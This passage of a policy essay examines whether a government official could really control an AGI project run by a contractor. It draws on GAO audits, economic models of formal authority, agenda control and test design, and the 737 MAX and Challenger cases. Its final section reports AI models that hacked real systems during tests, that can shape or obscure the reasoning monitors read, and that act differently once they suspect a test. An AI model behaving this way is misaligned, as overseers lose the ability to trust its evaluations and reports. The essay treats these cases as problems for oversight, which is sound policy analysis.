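GAO would also have required a fixed end date and a finite product, such as a report, and would have had federal employees do the work if the government's need was long or indefinite. Taken literally, this guideline would rule out an AGI operator, but it is a poor argument against contractor operation in general because GAO was writing about consultants and the government has long used contractors to run laboratories. It is a better argument against relying on the operator for advice year after year.

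The Energy Department's use of a utility consultant shows how an agency loses institutional knowledge. The department's Albuquerque office hired a company in 1983 and again in 1988, for about $4.9 million in total, to help with the electricity and gas supply of government laboratories and plants. The company testified for the department and the Air Force in a New Mexico rate case and proposed the work orders for its own continued work on that case. The contract also required it to develop the strategy for presenting the government's side in a Colorado dispute. The department's own rules barred contractors from drafting or presenting such testimony on the government's behalf.

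The contractor had several more years of experience than the official who monitored the work. That official, who was close to retirement but already training others, was the only person in the agency who knew the field. An Energy contracting official believed that the agency had enough control because a government representative had to attend every meeting where decisions were made, but acknowledged that contractors were "on the edge" of making policy. According to the contractor, government representatives had not always turned up on schedule, but the agencies had since corrected this. Attendance gives an agency little control if the person attending knows less than the contractor.

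EPA hired a contractor to help decide what work contractors could do. Under a $9 million management contract, the company had to develop criteria and definitions for identifying "inherently governmental activities" and analyze staffing options, including how much work to give to contractors. GAO thought the company appeared to be taking the lead in shaping important policy. It also saw a possible conflict of interest, because the company might later do some of the work it had classified as suitable for contractors. EPA officials said the agency probably should have done the company's work itself but did not have enough staff or expertise. The agency also lacked the in-house ability to direct and monitor the contract. An AGI operator would be in much the same position as the company if it proposed the test scores above which it needed the government's permission to continue.

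### Why agencies relied on contractors

GAO asked 48 officials about 24 of the questioned contracts. Twenty-six said their agency did not have enough staff to do the work, and four said it did. Nineteen said their agency lacked the expertise, ten said it had enough, and 14 were not sure. The unsure answers may be the most worrying, because an agency that does not know whether it has the expertise to do a job will also struggle to judge whether a contractor has done it well.

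Staff ceilings were a large part of the reason. EPA budget officials told GAO that they could get approval for contract money much more easily than for new positions. At the Energy Department, annual contract spending on services rose from about $6.7 billion in fiscal year 1979 to $15.3 billion in 1989, while the number of department employees fell from 19,600 in 1980 to about 16,500 in 1989.

Still, it is easier for an agency to blame a staff ceiling than its own poor planning, and the Pentagon's experience gives some reason to doubt that ceilings were the main problem. Congress had lifted the Pentagon's civilian ceilings every year since fiscal year 1986. Five years later, the department's inspector general found little evidence that program officials had seriously tried to work out how many people they needed. Of the armed forces, only the Navy had begun an effort to operate without ceilings.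 It planned to recruit 3,178 engineers and managers, and it started the effort after a major procurement fraud scandal. An AGI project with a generous budget and no staff ceiling could still end up with only four people reading the operator's files if nobody made hiring a priority.

### Reactors, Superfund and the Hubble telescope

GAO did not measure how contractors affected decisions under the contracts it questioned, partly because much of the work was unfinished. For evidence of harm, it relied on earlier investigations, many by other bodies, and cautioned that the problems found in those investigations did not necessarily involve consultants or governmental functions.

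The Energy Department's reactors for making nuclear weapons material are the nearest match to a GOCO AGI project, because contractors operated them for the government. In 1987 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reported that the department had relied almost entirely on these contractors to identify safety concerns and recommend responses. The contractors had large permanent staffs at the sites, while the department had few people there. Two years later the council reported that the department had to rely mainly on the contractor running a reactor to assess problems there.

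In June 1989 the Energy Secretary complained publicly that the department's own managers lacked the technical skills to run the weapons plants and were supplying unreliable information about the plants' problems. The Secretary had begun to take part in every major decision because the information was too optimistic. Since these were federal managers, adding government employees between the operator and the deciding official would not help much if those employees could not check what the operator told them.

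Contractors received between 80 and 90 percent of Superfund's money each year. The Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on technical questions, reported in 1989 that government workers still made the official decisions. But staff turnover, inexperience and heavy workloads could make an agency depend on contractors' expertise rather than just use it. EPA also worried that contractors might recommend cleanup methods sold by their own subsidiaries.

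The Hubble Space Telescope is the only one of the three examples in which a particular approval stands out. The company that made the telescope's main mirror said in its proposal that it would rely entirely on a single test instrument and would not test the optics again at a later stage of assembly. NASA accepted the proposal, and the optical system failed. NASA concluded in 1990 that its managers had not followed the manufacturing with reasonable diligence and should have recognized the risk from the test plan. The company had disclosed its plan, and NASA had full authority to demand another test. A deciding official could likewise approve an operator's evaluation plan even though its weakness is written in it.

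These cases support the claim that an agency without its own expertise can miss serious problems. They are poor evidence of how often that happens, because GAO chose cases where things had gone wrong.

### What later audits added

GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2008) found that agencies still kept poor track of their advisers. Auditors reviewed 334 contract actions that ten agencies had labeled advisory, and about 18 percent had the wrong label, including maintenance of a fitness center and installation of telephone cabling. The Department of Veterans Affairs could not explain where its figures came from, and the Air Force had based its figures on the previous year's. GAO called the reported spending "inaccurate to the point of being meaningless", and every official it asked said that nobody used the numbers to manage anything.

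The same audit has a more useful finding about dependence. Around 70 percent of the contract actions were for services that the agency bought again when the contract ended. Over 70 percent of those repeat purchases went to the same contractor, about half of them without competition. The contractor may have done good work, but through repeat awards its staff also come to know more about a program's history than the agency's staff do.

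GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) reviewed seven Pentagon acquisitions, all of which included services that closely supported inherently governmental functions. The auditors found no evidence in the documents that anyone had considered the possible loss of government control before hiring the contractors. Pentagon staff did not know that such contracts needed extra oversight.

The civilian agencies did little better. GAO's *Managing Service Contracts*, from December 2011, covers 230 statements of work for professional and management support at five agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security and the National Science Foundation. More than half were for services that closely supported governmental functions. Few of the officials said they had considered this or dealt with the risks before the award, according to a passage quoted in Nextgov's *GAO* (2012). They checked whether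 the work was inherently governmental, as purchasing rules required, but none said their reviews had specifically determined whether it closely supported governmental functions. Congress had by then ordered civilian agencies to compile yearly inventories of their service contracts, partly to find this kind of work, as GAO explained in 2012.

These later audits are evidence that agencies neglected precautions. An agency can skip the paperwork and still make its own decisions, and the auditors did not establish how many officials had decided independently.

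### What agencies reported about buying AI

GAO's newest evidence is directly about AI and comes from *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published in April. Auditors interviewed officials at five agencies and studied 13 AI acquisitions at four of them, ranging from a chatbot for building maintenance to software that identifies potential military targets. The 13 acquisitions are not representative of federal AI buying in general, and none required an official to decide whether to train a frontier model.

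Officials at all five agencies said limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers was a challenge. At VA, a team buying software to help assess veterans' benefit claims struggled to write criteria for comparing vendors. Officials at all five agencies also had trouble working out how to test AI systems before and after buying them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops measurement standards, told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet. If agencies find it hard to test finished commercial products, an official judging a new and more capable system should expect more difficulty.

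Agencies got some AI tools without asking for them. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, got a chatbot with its maintenance-tracking software because the vendor offered one. Officials found it easier to refuse a bad price, which they could judge without understanding the technology. The Army rejected a proposal to charge around $300,000 per vehicle per year for AI targeting software, which would have cost more than $500 million a year across the fleet.

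The agencies also had trouble keeping records of what they learned. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images was poor at distinguishing between types of dwellings. They gave the vendor feedback but did not document it. FEMA chose to continue with the vendor for another 12 months, but has since retired the system. The vendor may well have had a better record of the model's faults than the government did. None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO studied required staff to collect such lessons systematically, and all four agreed to change their policies.

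The Pentagon's Maven program, which bought the target-finding software, began without well-defined requirements, and its officials learned that they could not hold vendors accountable without them. They later added more specific requirements to follow-on contracts and built teams that included computer scientists, software engineers and testing staff. They also gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger purchases. An AGI project could build similar teams if it were willing to pay for them, but it would have more trouble reproducing the competition. Once a single operator had trained the government's only system, the official would have no rival product to compare it with.

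## How the party that prepares a decision can settle it

An official can have full legal power over a decision but little influence on its outcome, even if the official is diligent and the operator that prepares the decision doesn't lie. Economists have explained how this happens, and some of their results apply quite directly to an operator that writes the options and designs the tests.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

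*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a boss with the right to decide hires a subordinate to investigate several possible projects. At first the projects all look alike, and at least one would do the boss serious harm. Both then try to find out what each project would bring. Each learns either everything or nothing, and the more effort they put in, the more likely they are to learn everything.

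A boss who has learned everything about the projects picks the best one, whatever the subordinate advises. A boss who has learned nothing does best to approve the informed subordinate's proposal, because choosing another project blindly could turn out much worse. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a deciding official has a 10% chance of understanding the options and the operator has a 90% chance. The official then makes the real choice in 10% of cases. In 81% (0.9 × 0.9), only the operator understands the options, so the operator makes the choice and the official signs the approval. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough to act, so nothing happens.

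The official may be fairly content with this. If the official's best project is worth B to them, and the operator's favorite is worth half of that on average, the official can expect 0.1B from the cases they understand and about 0.4B from the cases they do not. About four-fifths of the benefit therefore comes from signing proposals that the official cannot judge.

An official who trusts the operator studies the projects less. In the model, the gain from becoming informed is (1 − αe)B, where α is the share of B that the official gets from the operator's favorite project and e is the operator's chance of being informed. With the figures above, this is 0.55B. If the official thinks the operator's favorite is worth 90% of B, the gain falls to 0.19B, and an official with other work will probably do that instead.

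Overload and urgency have the same effect. Aghion and Tirole prove that the more urgent a decision is, the more likely a boss is to rubber-stamp a proposal. Their examples are company directors and outside members of thesis juries, who usually have to accept the document if they first get involved when it arrives. The Tuesday official also got involved when the package arrived. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without formally modeling it, that a subordinate with a self-serving project might submit it late to leave less time for scrutiny. A boss who understood this would examine late proposals harder, so the official has good reason to be suspicious of the Thursday deadline.

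Discouragingly, the model also implies that the better an operator understands the system, the closer its interests must be to the official's before it volunteers information. Before the investigation starts, the subordinate may know something that would make the boss's own inquiry easier. The boss's favorite project would give the subordinate some fraction of the benefit of its own favorite, and sharing helps the subordinate only if that fraction exceeds its chance of being informed. An operator with a 90% chance of being informed would therefore share only if the official's preferred choice gave it more than 90% of what it wanted.

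Giving the operator some real authority is still useful. A subordinate who expects the boss to overrule every proposal has less reason to investigate, so the boss loses good proposals along with bad ones. Aghion and Tirole even find that a boss can benefit from having slightly too many subordinates to supervise, because being overloaded makes the boss's promise not to interfere believable. That is sensible for a company with many small projects, but much less attractive if one of the proposals could let a dangerous system loose inside a government data center.

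The case for rubber-stamping assumes that the subordinate's favorite project is at least somewhat better for the boss than doing nothing, which may not be true for AI. Aghion and Tirole mostly make this assumption, but in a footnote they consider the case where one of the plausible projects is worse than nothing. An uninformed boss can then refuse to approve anything until the subordinate hands over evidence ruling out the harmful project. This gives an official in this position some real power, as long as the official can verify the evidence. If the evidence is a summary of tests that only the operator can rerun, the official still has to trust the operator.

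It would also be hard for outsiders to tell who had real authority in an AGI project. Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates censor themselves when they expect to lose. An official who never refuses a proposal might therefore be powerless, or might be so formidable that the operator only sends proposals it knows will pass, so counting refusals would not reliably show who has real authority. Because real authority is difficult to measure, Aghion and Tirole offer examples from business rather than a systematic test of their theory.

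### Control over the options

Even an official who understands everything can lose control of a decision if someone else writes the list of options. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) presents the standard model, which is about local budgets. In many places a school board or a public agency proposes a budget, and residents can only vote yes or no. If they vote no, the law sets a fallback, which may be last year's budget or no budget at all. The board wants to spend as much as it can, so it proposes the largest budget that a majority will prefer to the fallback.

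In a hypothetical deployment decision, the options run from 0 (no use) to 10 (unrestricted use throughout the project). The official prefers 3, perhaps a trial with fifty researchers, and equally dislikes options the same distance above and below it. The operator prefers 8. It offers the official one option, and if the official refuses, the system stays off, at 0.

The official is indifferent between 0 and 6, because both are three steps from the 3 they want. The official will therefore approve any offer just below 6, so the operator will offer something very close to 6. The official ends up with about twice as much deployment as they wanted, even though they knew exactly what they were approving and nobody misled them.

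What the official will accept depends as much on what happens if they refuse as on the offer itself. Suppose a delay would leave expensive machines idle and bring angry calls from the White House. Refusal might then feel as bad to the official as −1, a point below "no use" on the scale. Because −1 is four steps below 3, the official will accept anything up to 7, which is four steps above it.

| How the official values refusal | Steps away from 3 | Most the official will accept |
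|---|---|---|
| 2 (a small trial continues) | 1 | 4 |
| 0 (no use) | 3 | 6 |
| −1 (no use, plus a costly delay) | 4 | 7 |
| −2 (no use, plus a very costly delay) | 5 | 8 |

At −2 the operator gets exactly what it wants and has no reason to ask for more.

The first row reflects a result that Romer and Rosenthal call seemingly perverse. Voters can be better off if the school board may raise some tax without asking them, because the board can then no longer threaten them with closed schools. In an AGI project, the official could be in a stronger position if the contract let a small, closely watched trial continue after a refusal than if every refusal stopped all use. Stopping all use sounds stricter, but it would make refusal more painful, and the operator could exploit that.

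A longer list of options does not necessarily help the official. Suppose the three options in the Tuesday package (900 researchers, 200, or a ten-week wait) correspond to 10, just under 6, and 0. The official will choose 200 researchers, as if the operator had offered only that. The 900 option makes the package look more balanced, but the official gains nothing from an option they would never choose.

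If the official can add an option, they can write in 3 and choose it, and the operator's preference for 8 no longer matters. This is why GAO's old threshold, whether an agency could still develop options of its own, was a good one. But to write in 3, the official has to know that a trial with fifty people is technically possible, which fifty to choose, and whether such a small trial would reveal the failures the official is worried about.

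Romer and Rosenthal modeled a single vote and assumed that everyone knew its consequences and that the proposer knew what the voters wanted. An operator that misjudged the official could ask for 7 and get nothing. They also assumed that the proposer could not change the fallback, but an AGI operator that reserves machines before it has approval makes refusal more expensive. Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The 1978 paper has no data. It proposed a test on Oregon school districts, where the amount a board could levy without a vote depended partly on what the district had spent in 1916, but Romer and Rosenthal were still developing that test.

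Allowing more than one proposal does not always weaken the proposer. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a proposer who can make a series of offers to a legislature, adjusting each one to the policy left in place by the last vote. In a wide range of policy settings, the proposer gets their favorite outcome regardless of the starting policy or how sophisticated the voters are. This result is about groups, whose members can disagree about which change is an improvement, so it does not apply to a single official with stable preferences. It could be relevant to a voting board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposed, although a supermajority rule might change the result.

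### Control over the test

In the options model, the official knew the outcome of each choice. If the official is instead unsure whether the system is safe, the operator can influence the decision by choosing which test to run. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that this can work even if the operator reports every result truthfully and the official knows that the operator is trying to influence the decision.

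"Bayesian Persuasion" (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions and chooses the investigation, but must report its full outcome. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts 30%. But the prosecutor can choose an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Half of the people it implicates are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, and the conviction rate is 60%.

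The same method works for a deployment decision. Suppose that the official starts out 80% sure that the system is safe and needs to be 90% sure to approve it. The operator wants approval in any case. It designs a test that passes every safe system and 44% of unsafe ones. Consider 100 such decisions:

- 80 of the systems are safe, and all 80 pass.
- 20 are unsafe. About 9 of them pass, and about 11 fail.
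- The official sees 89 passes, of which 80 are safe. That is 90%, so the official approves all 89.

About one approved system in ten is unsafe. The official would have refused all 100 systems with no test and approved 80 with a perfect one. The operator has gained nine approvals by making the test worse in a particular way, and all nine are for unsafe systems.

The test leaves the official no better off than refusing everything. Someone who needs to be 90% sure is treating one unsafe approval as nine times as bad as one safe approval is good, so the 80 good approvals and the 9 bad ones cancel out, apart from rounding. A perfect test would have given the official the 80 good approvals without the 9 bad ones. The operator chose the 44% figure so that a pass would make the official just confident enough to approve. If the test were slightly more lenient, a pass would not persuade the official,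 and if it were stricter, the operator would get fewer approvals.

An operator probably could not tune a test this precisely, because nobody knows how many unsafe systems a given test would pass. But the operator could get a similar result without consciously trying, by testing for the failures it thinks it has fixed or leaving out the conditions most likely to cause trouble.

The assumptions are demanding. Both sides must start with the same beliefs, the official must understand how lenient the test is, and the operator must report the result truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that truthful reporting is realistic in some settings. American prosecutors, for example, must disclose evidence that favors the accused, and drug companies must submit trial designs to regulators before the trials begin. This kind of disclosure would be good for an AGI project, but it would not prevent the result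 above, because the official there already saw the test plan and every score.

An official who does not understand the test is worse off. Suppose they wrongly believe it passes only 10% of unsafe systems. After a pass, they will be almost 98% sure the system is safe, when the right figure is 90%. The operator could then use an even more lenient test and still get approval. In the Tuesday case, it seems more likely that the official misunderstands the test than that they understand everything.

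Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other form of communication, including lying, would work better for the operator against a rational official who understands the situation, so 89% is the most the operator can achieve. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, Kamenica's 2019 review of later research, reports that the official is sometimes better off with a less trustworthy operator. If the official suspects that the operator sometimes changes the results, a pass is weaker evidence, and the operator may have to choose a more informative test to persuade the official.

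### When the operator has less control

Shared goals help most when they are strong. If the operator wanted 3 on the deployment scale, it would offer 3. In the test example, though, sharing some of the official's concerns may not be enough. An operator that would be unhappy to see an unsafe system approved, but would still prefer approval to refusal, would choose exactly the same 44% test. The test becomes perfect only when the operator would prefer to see unsafe systems refused. An operator's staff might well feel this way about a system that could kill them, but they might not if the likely harm were a loss of data discovered two years later.

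Kamenica and Gentzkow find that bringing two parties' goals closer can make the evidence one gives the other more or less informative. If the official needs less persuading, the operator can reveal less and still get approval.

An AGI project would involve dozens of decisions, and repetition changes the incentives on both sides. An official could refuse an offer of 6 and accept a worse result now, to teach the operator to offer 3 next time. Aghion and Tirole describe bosses who build a reputation for intervening only in important matters, which preserves the subordinate's initiative without giving up control of those matters. The operator can build a reputation too. Research that Kamenica reviews suggests that a sender who deals with a series of short-term decision-makers can make its reports credible through reputation alone, and an operator that outlasts five political appointees is very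 well placed to do so. The 44% test would then be easier to use, because the official would be right to believe the reported results.

The official could also investigate independently. When the operator has chosen its test perfectly, a pass leaves the official indifferent between approving and refusing, so even a little extra information is valuable. But the operator can plan for this. Suppose the official's staff announce a check that passes every safe system and catches half of the unsafe ones that the operator's test lets through. The operator can then loosen its own test until it passes 89% of unsafe systems. Half of those get past the official's check, so the official again approves nine unsafe systems out of 100 decisions. In this example, the check reduces that number only if it catches more than about 56% of unsafe systems or if the operator does not know about it in advance. Kamenica's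 review mentions the more general problem that a decision-maker's ability to gather more information can either help or hurt them.

A second adviser can do much more, depending on what that adviser wants and can test. If the second adviser wanted to stop the deployment and could run any test that the operator could, Kamenica's method implies that the official would learn the truth, because the adviser could gain by testing further whenever the operator's test left any doubt. If the second adviser also wanted approval, the official might be no better off, since neither the adviser nor the operator would have a reason to expose the nine unsafe systems.

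The second team also needs full access. Kamenica reports that competing advisers are certain to reveal at least as much as cooperating advisers only if each adviser can add, alone, any further information that all of them could produce together. A rival team that can only send questions through a chat window does not come close to meeting this condition.

### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what happens when an approving agency lacks information. Boeing applied to certify the plane in June 2012, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved it in March 2017. The plane's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software could push its nose down automatically. MAX crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people in total. The first two safety issues listed in a later review by the FAA (2021) were that MCAS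 relied on a single sensor and that it could reset and repeat its commands.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which had an independent chair and 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, wrote *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Its cover letter describes how the MCAS software changed during development. Boeing designed it for tight turns at high speed, then modified it for flight at low speed with the nose high, and in the process it went from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive".

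Some FAA staff did not know about this change. The Transportation Department's inspector general examined who had known what in a timeline that made no recommendations (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) says that Boeing had not submitted certification documents about the modifications, which included a significant increase in the software's power to lower the nose. Courthouse News reported that the engineers responsible for certifying the plane did not hear about the changes, although government staff involved in flight testing did.

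So the information had reached the government but not the people who needed it for the decision. In an AGI project, if one of the operator's engineers mentioned a worrying result to someone in the program office, the operator could truthfully say that it had told the government, even though the official who signed the package might never hear of the result.

The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees under a long-standing arrangement. By 2016 Boeing's engineers were handling 87% of the plane's certification, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to a later inspector general's audit reported in Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reported that the joint review found signs of "undue pressures" on these employees.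 The review concluded that the FAA was too little involved, and knew too little about MCAS, to have properly assessed Boeing's certification plans for the software. The FAA had also assigned too few specialists to the new design, as Insurance Journal (2019) noted.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Boeing had real authority over MCAS and, for the work the FAA had delegated, some of the formal authority too. Kamenica and Gentzkow's test-choice model fits less well, because it assumes a judge who knows what the test covers and hears every result, whereas the certifying engineers had an outdated understanding of the software itself.

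The FAA's review was also limited in scope because the MAX was a new version of a plane it had first certified in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer has to show that the changed parts of a design and the areas they affect meet the applicable standards, but not that the unaffected parts do. The joint review found that the FAA had followed this rule, and that the rule worked well for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how the systems and the pilots would interact. Each time an AGI operator improved its model slightly, it could similarly argue that the official only needs to look at what is new because the last version passed.

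Following the procedure did not prevent the failure. The Department of Transportation inspector general published the final audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, in February 2021. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the audit found that the FAA and Boeing had followed established processes, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA missed the flaws during its certification work in 2015 and 2016 (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

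The evidence about Boeing's intentions is weaker. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the joint review had found that Boeing withheld key information, but the review's own cover letter only raises the question of whether "inadequate communications" were partly responsible. It is also uncertain whether the FAA would have stopped the plane if its engineers had known everything, though they would at least have had a reason to ask about the single sensor.

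Aghion and Tirole also describe arrangements in which a boss can stop a project after it has started, but only at a high cost, and so steps in only when the expected loss is large. The FAA's response to the MAX crashes fits this pattern. Nine days after the first crash, in Indonesia, it ordered changes to the flight manual that told pilots how to respond to the problem, but it did not ground the MAX until three days after the second. The high cost of grounding could explain the delay, but so could uncertainty about what caused the first crash. Still, an official who plans to approve an AI system now and withdraw it later if necessary should expect withdrawing it to be much harder than refusing it.

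### Challenger and pressure from the official

In the models so far, the preparer influences the person who approves, but before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, much of the influence went from the approvers to the preparers. The accident killed all seven astronauts on January 28, 1986. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate it, published its report that June.

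The contractor was Morton Thiokol, which made the motors of the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each motor. The forecast for the launch was unusually cold, and Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the O-rings and let hot gas escape. In a teleconference with NASA officials on the evening before the launch, they recommended in writing that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, their temperature on the coldest previous flight.

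Officials at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected to Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. One of them, George Hardy, said he was "appalled" by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about half an hour. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers decided to recommend launching.

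NASA asked for the new recommendation in writing, and a Thiokol vice president signed and faxed it. In it, Thiokol admitted that the O-rings would be colder than on any earlier flight but called the temperature data inconclusive. The fax did not mention the 53°F limit or the engineers who still disagreed, and the senior NASA officials who gave final approval for the launch knew about neither. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, and against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the senior officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

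Anyone reading that fax would have seen a contractor advising its customer to launch, when the contractor was largely repeating what the customer's own staff wanted to hear. Because Hardy had promised not to overrule Thiokol, NASA could launch only if Thiokol changed its mind. His promise sounds like respect for expert advice, but it also put all the pressure on Thiokol.

Aghion and Tirole's self-censoring subordinate partly explains this. A contractor that depends on an agency for much of its business will hesitate to send a recommendation that the agency has just attacked. An AGI operator would have the same problem if the department had already promised the White House a working system by the end of the month. In the Tuesday case, if the official's superiors are in a hurry rather than the operator, the operator's engineers may be the only people arguing for the ten-week wait, and their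 managers may have taken that argument out of the package.

The burden of proof had also moved. Thiokol's head of engineering told the commission that contractors normally had to prove they were ready to fly, but that night they felt they had to prove they were not. In the earlier example, an official who was 80% sure that a system was safe refused it because they needed to be 90% sure. If the official will approve unless someone proves that the system is dangerous, 80% is enough, so the operator can get approval without a clever test.

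The engineers could not prove their case, partly because they compared only the flights on which the O-rings had shown damage. One of those flights had launched at 75°F, so the link with cold looked weak. The Rogers Commission also included the flights without damage, which neither NASA nor Thiokol had done. It found only three incidents of O-ring heat damage on the 20 flights at 66°F or above, while all four flights at 63°F or below had shown it. The engineers had every reason to make the strongest case against launching, so this was not the kind of persuasion that Kamenica and Gentzkow describe. A badly chosen comparison can mislead an official even if the people who chose it are right and are trying to help.

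Government staff can also keep objections from reaching the official who decides. Mulloy and Hardy were government employees who heard the engineers' objections directly but did not pass them on to the superiors who approved the launch. A federal program office between an AGI operator and the deciding official could do the same, and might write in its covering note on the Thursday package only that the contractor recommends going ahead.

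## What AI developers know that officials do not

The NASA officials who approved Challenger's last launch lacked two facts that would have fitted on one page. An official deciding whether to deploy an AI system would lack far more information. The developer knows what it trained the system on, what earlier versions did, which tests it dropped and how hard its staff tried to make the system do something dangerous. Since no government AGI project exists, the evidence comes from private companies, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. They sell products to the public, which a GOCO operator might not, but they have much the same problem of explaining a system to people who did not build it.

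### What a report leaves out

After pre-training a model on text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. A badly designed task can reward cheating or recklessness, and the finished model may keep the habit. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. To find the origin of the biased reasoning in the most worrying incident, the company's researchers searched past models and training data, which someone with only the finished model could not have done. They found examples in training transcripts but no single root cause.

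Two of the four incidents involved unreleased systems, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and a research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. Developers can see whether a bad behavior grows or fades from one version to the next, but outsiders who receive only the final version can't.

A test score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw an ability out of a model with better prompts, more attempts, extra tools or further training. If an operator reports that its model failed a hacking test, the official needs to know whether testers tried for an afternoon or a month. The report can state the hours, and an outsider with access to the model can try harder. Success would show that the model has the ability, but failure wouldn't rule it out, because a more patient attacker might still succeed.

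Ordinary access to a model can also mislead testers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, a safety filter passed some requests to a weaker model without telling the user. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic disclosed this only in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards, until it made the switch visible two days later. A tester who had not read the card could have recorded the weaker model's answers as Fable's.

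Discarded tests are very hard for outsiders to trace. Suppose an operator runs 60 tests, drops 12 as faulty and reports 48. Some of the 12 were probably faulty. An official's staff could rerun all 48, confirm every score, and still not know that the other 12 existed.

How far an outsider could check each kind of knowledge is a matter of judgment, but it is roughly as follows.

| What the developer knows | From a report | From access to the model | From inside the project |
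|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and history | Only what the developer describes | Hints from the model's behavior | Yes |
| Behavior of unreleased versions | If disclosed | Only if the access covers them | Yes |
| How hard testers tried | The stated effort | Partly, by trying harder | Yes |
| Discarded tests | If disclosed | No | Yes, if the logs survive |
| Internal incidents | If disclosed | No | Yes, if someone looks |
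| How scores became a risk level | The stated reasons | The scores, but not the reasoning | Mostly, by questioning the staff |

### Who set the threshold for GPT-5.6

Turning scores into a risk level takes the most judgment, and OpenAI did most of that work itself when it introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The company classifies dangerous abilities under its own Preparedness Framework, which has a "Critical" threshold for hacking. It tested the model on the Chromium and Firefox web browsers. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not autonomously produce a complete, working attack "under the conditions tested". OpenAI concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

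OpenAI wrote the threshold, set the test conditions, ran the tests, and judged the result. It warned that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model. It also hired outside testers to attack the safeguards, and one of its hacking benchmarks came from UC Berkeley researchers working with OpenAI and other companies. But an official who wanted to dispute the conclusion would need to know how close the model came, including how many steps of the attack it lacked and whether an average hacker could have supplied them. The word "autonomously" excludes that kind of help, which real attackers could provide.

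The system card also has a figure that an operator could present in two opposite ways. Models like GPT-5.6 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI measured how well the model could shape that reasoning on instruction, because a model that is good at this might also be able to hide its intentions. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* gives the rate as 1.3%, against 0.4% for the previous model at the same length of reasoning. An operator could truthfully write in a decision package that the rate remains very low or that it has tripled, and an official with two days to read 300 pages would probably remember whichever description the operator chose.

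### When a model may recognize a test

People test a system to find out what it will do when nobody is testing it. If the system can tell when it is being tested, a good result may show only how it behaves during tests. Suppose an operator reports harmful actions in two of 1,000 test runs, or one in 500. In 600 of the runs, the model wrote that it suspected a test, and both harmful actions came from the other 400. A better estimate for real use is then one in 200. Even that may be too low, because the model could have suspected a test in some of the 400 runs without writing it down.

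Tests can also overstate a model's risk. Anthropic simulated the conditions of its most worrying incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the runs, and two newer models behaved similarly in about 30%, but only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The newer models might have behaved better on a real network, or they might have made the same claim there, as Mythos 5 did in the real incident despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet.

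Reading the model's reasoning helps somewhat, but it can also mislead. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's researchers could investigate further than most outsiders. They restarted the model from the middle of the incident with edited evidence and examined activity inside the network, but that activity only weakly suggested that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

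An official can't do any of that personally, but can ask how often the model appeared to suspect it was being tested and whether it behaved differently in those runs. If the operator hasn't checked, the model's pass rate deserves less trust.

### What the government could test in 2026

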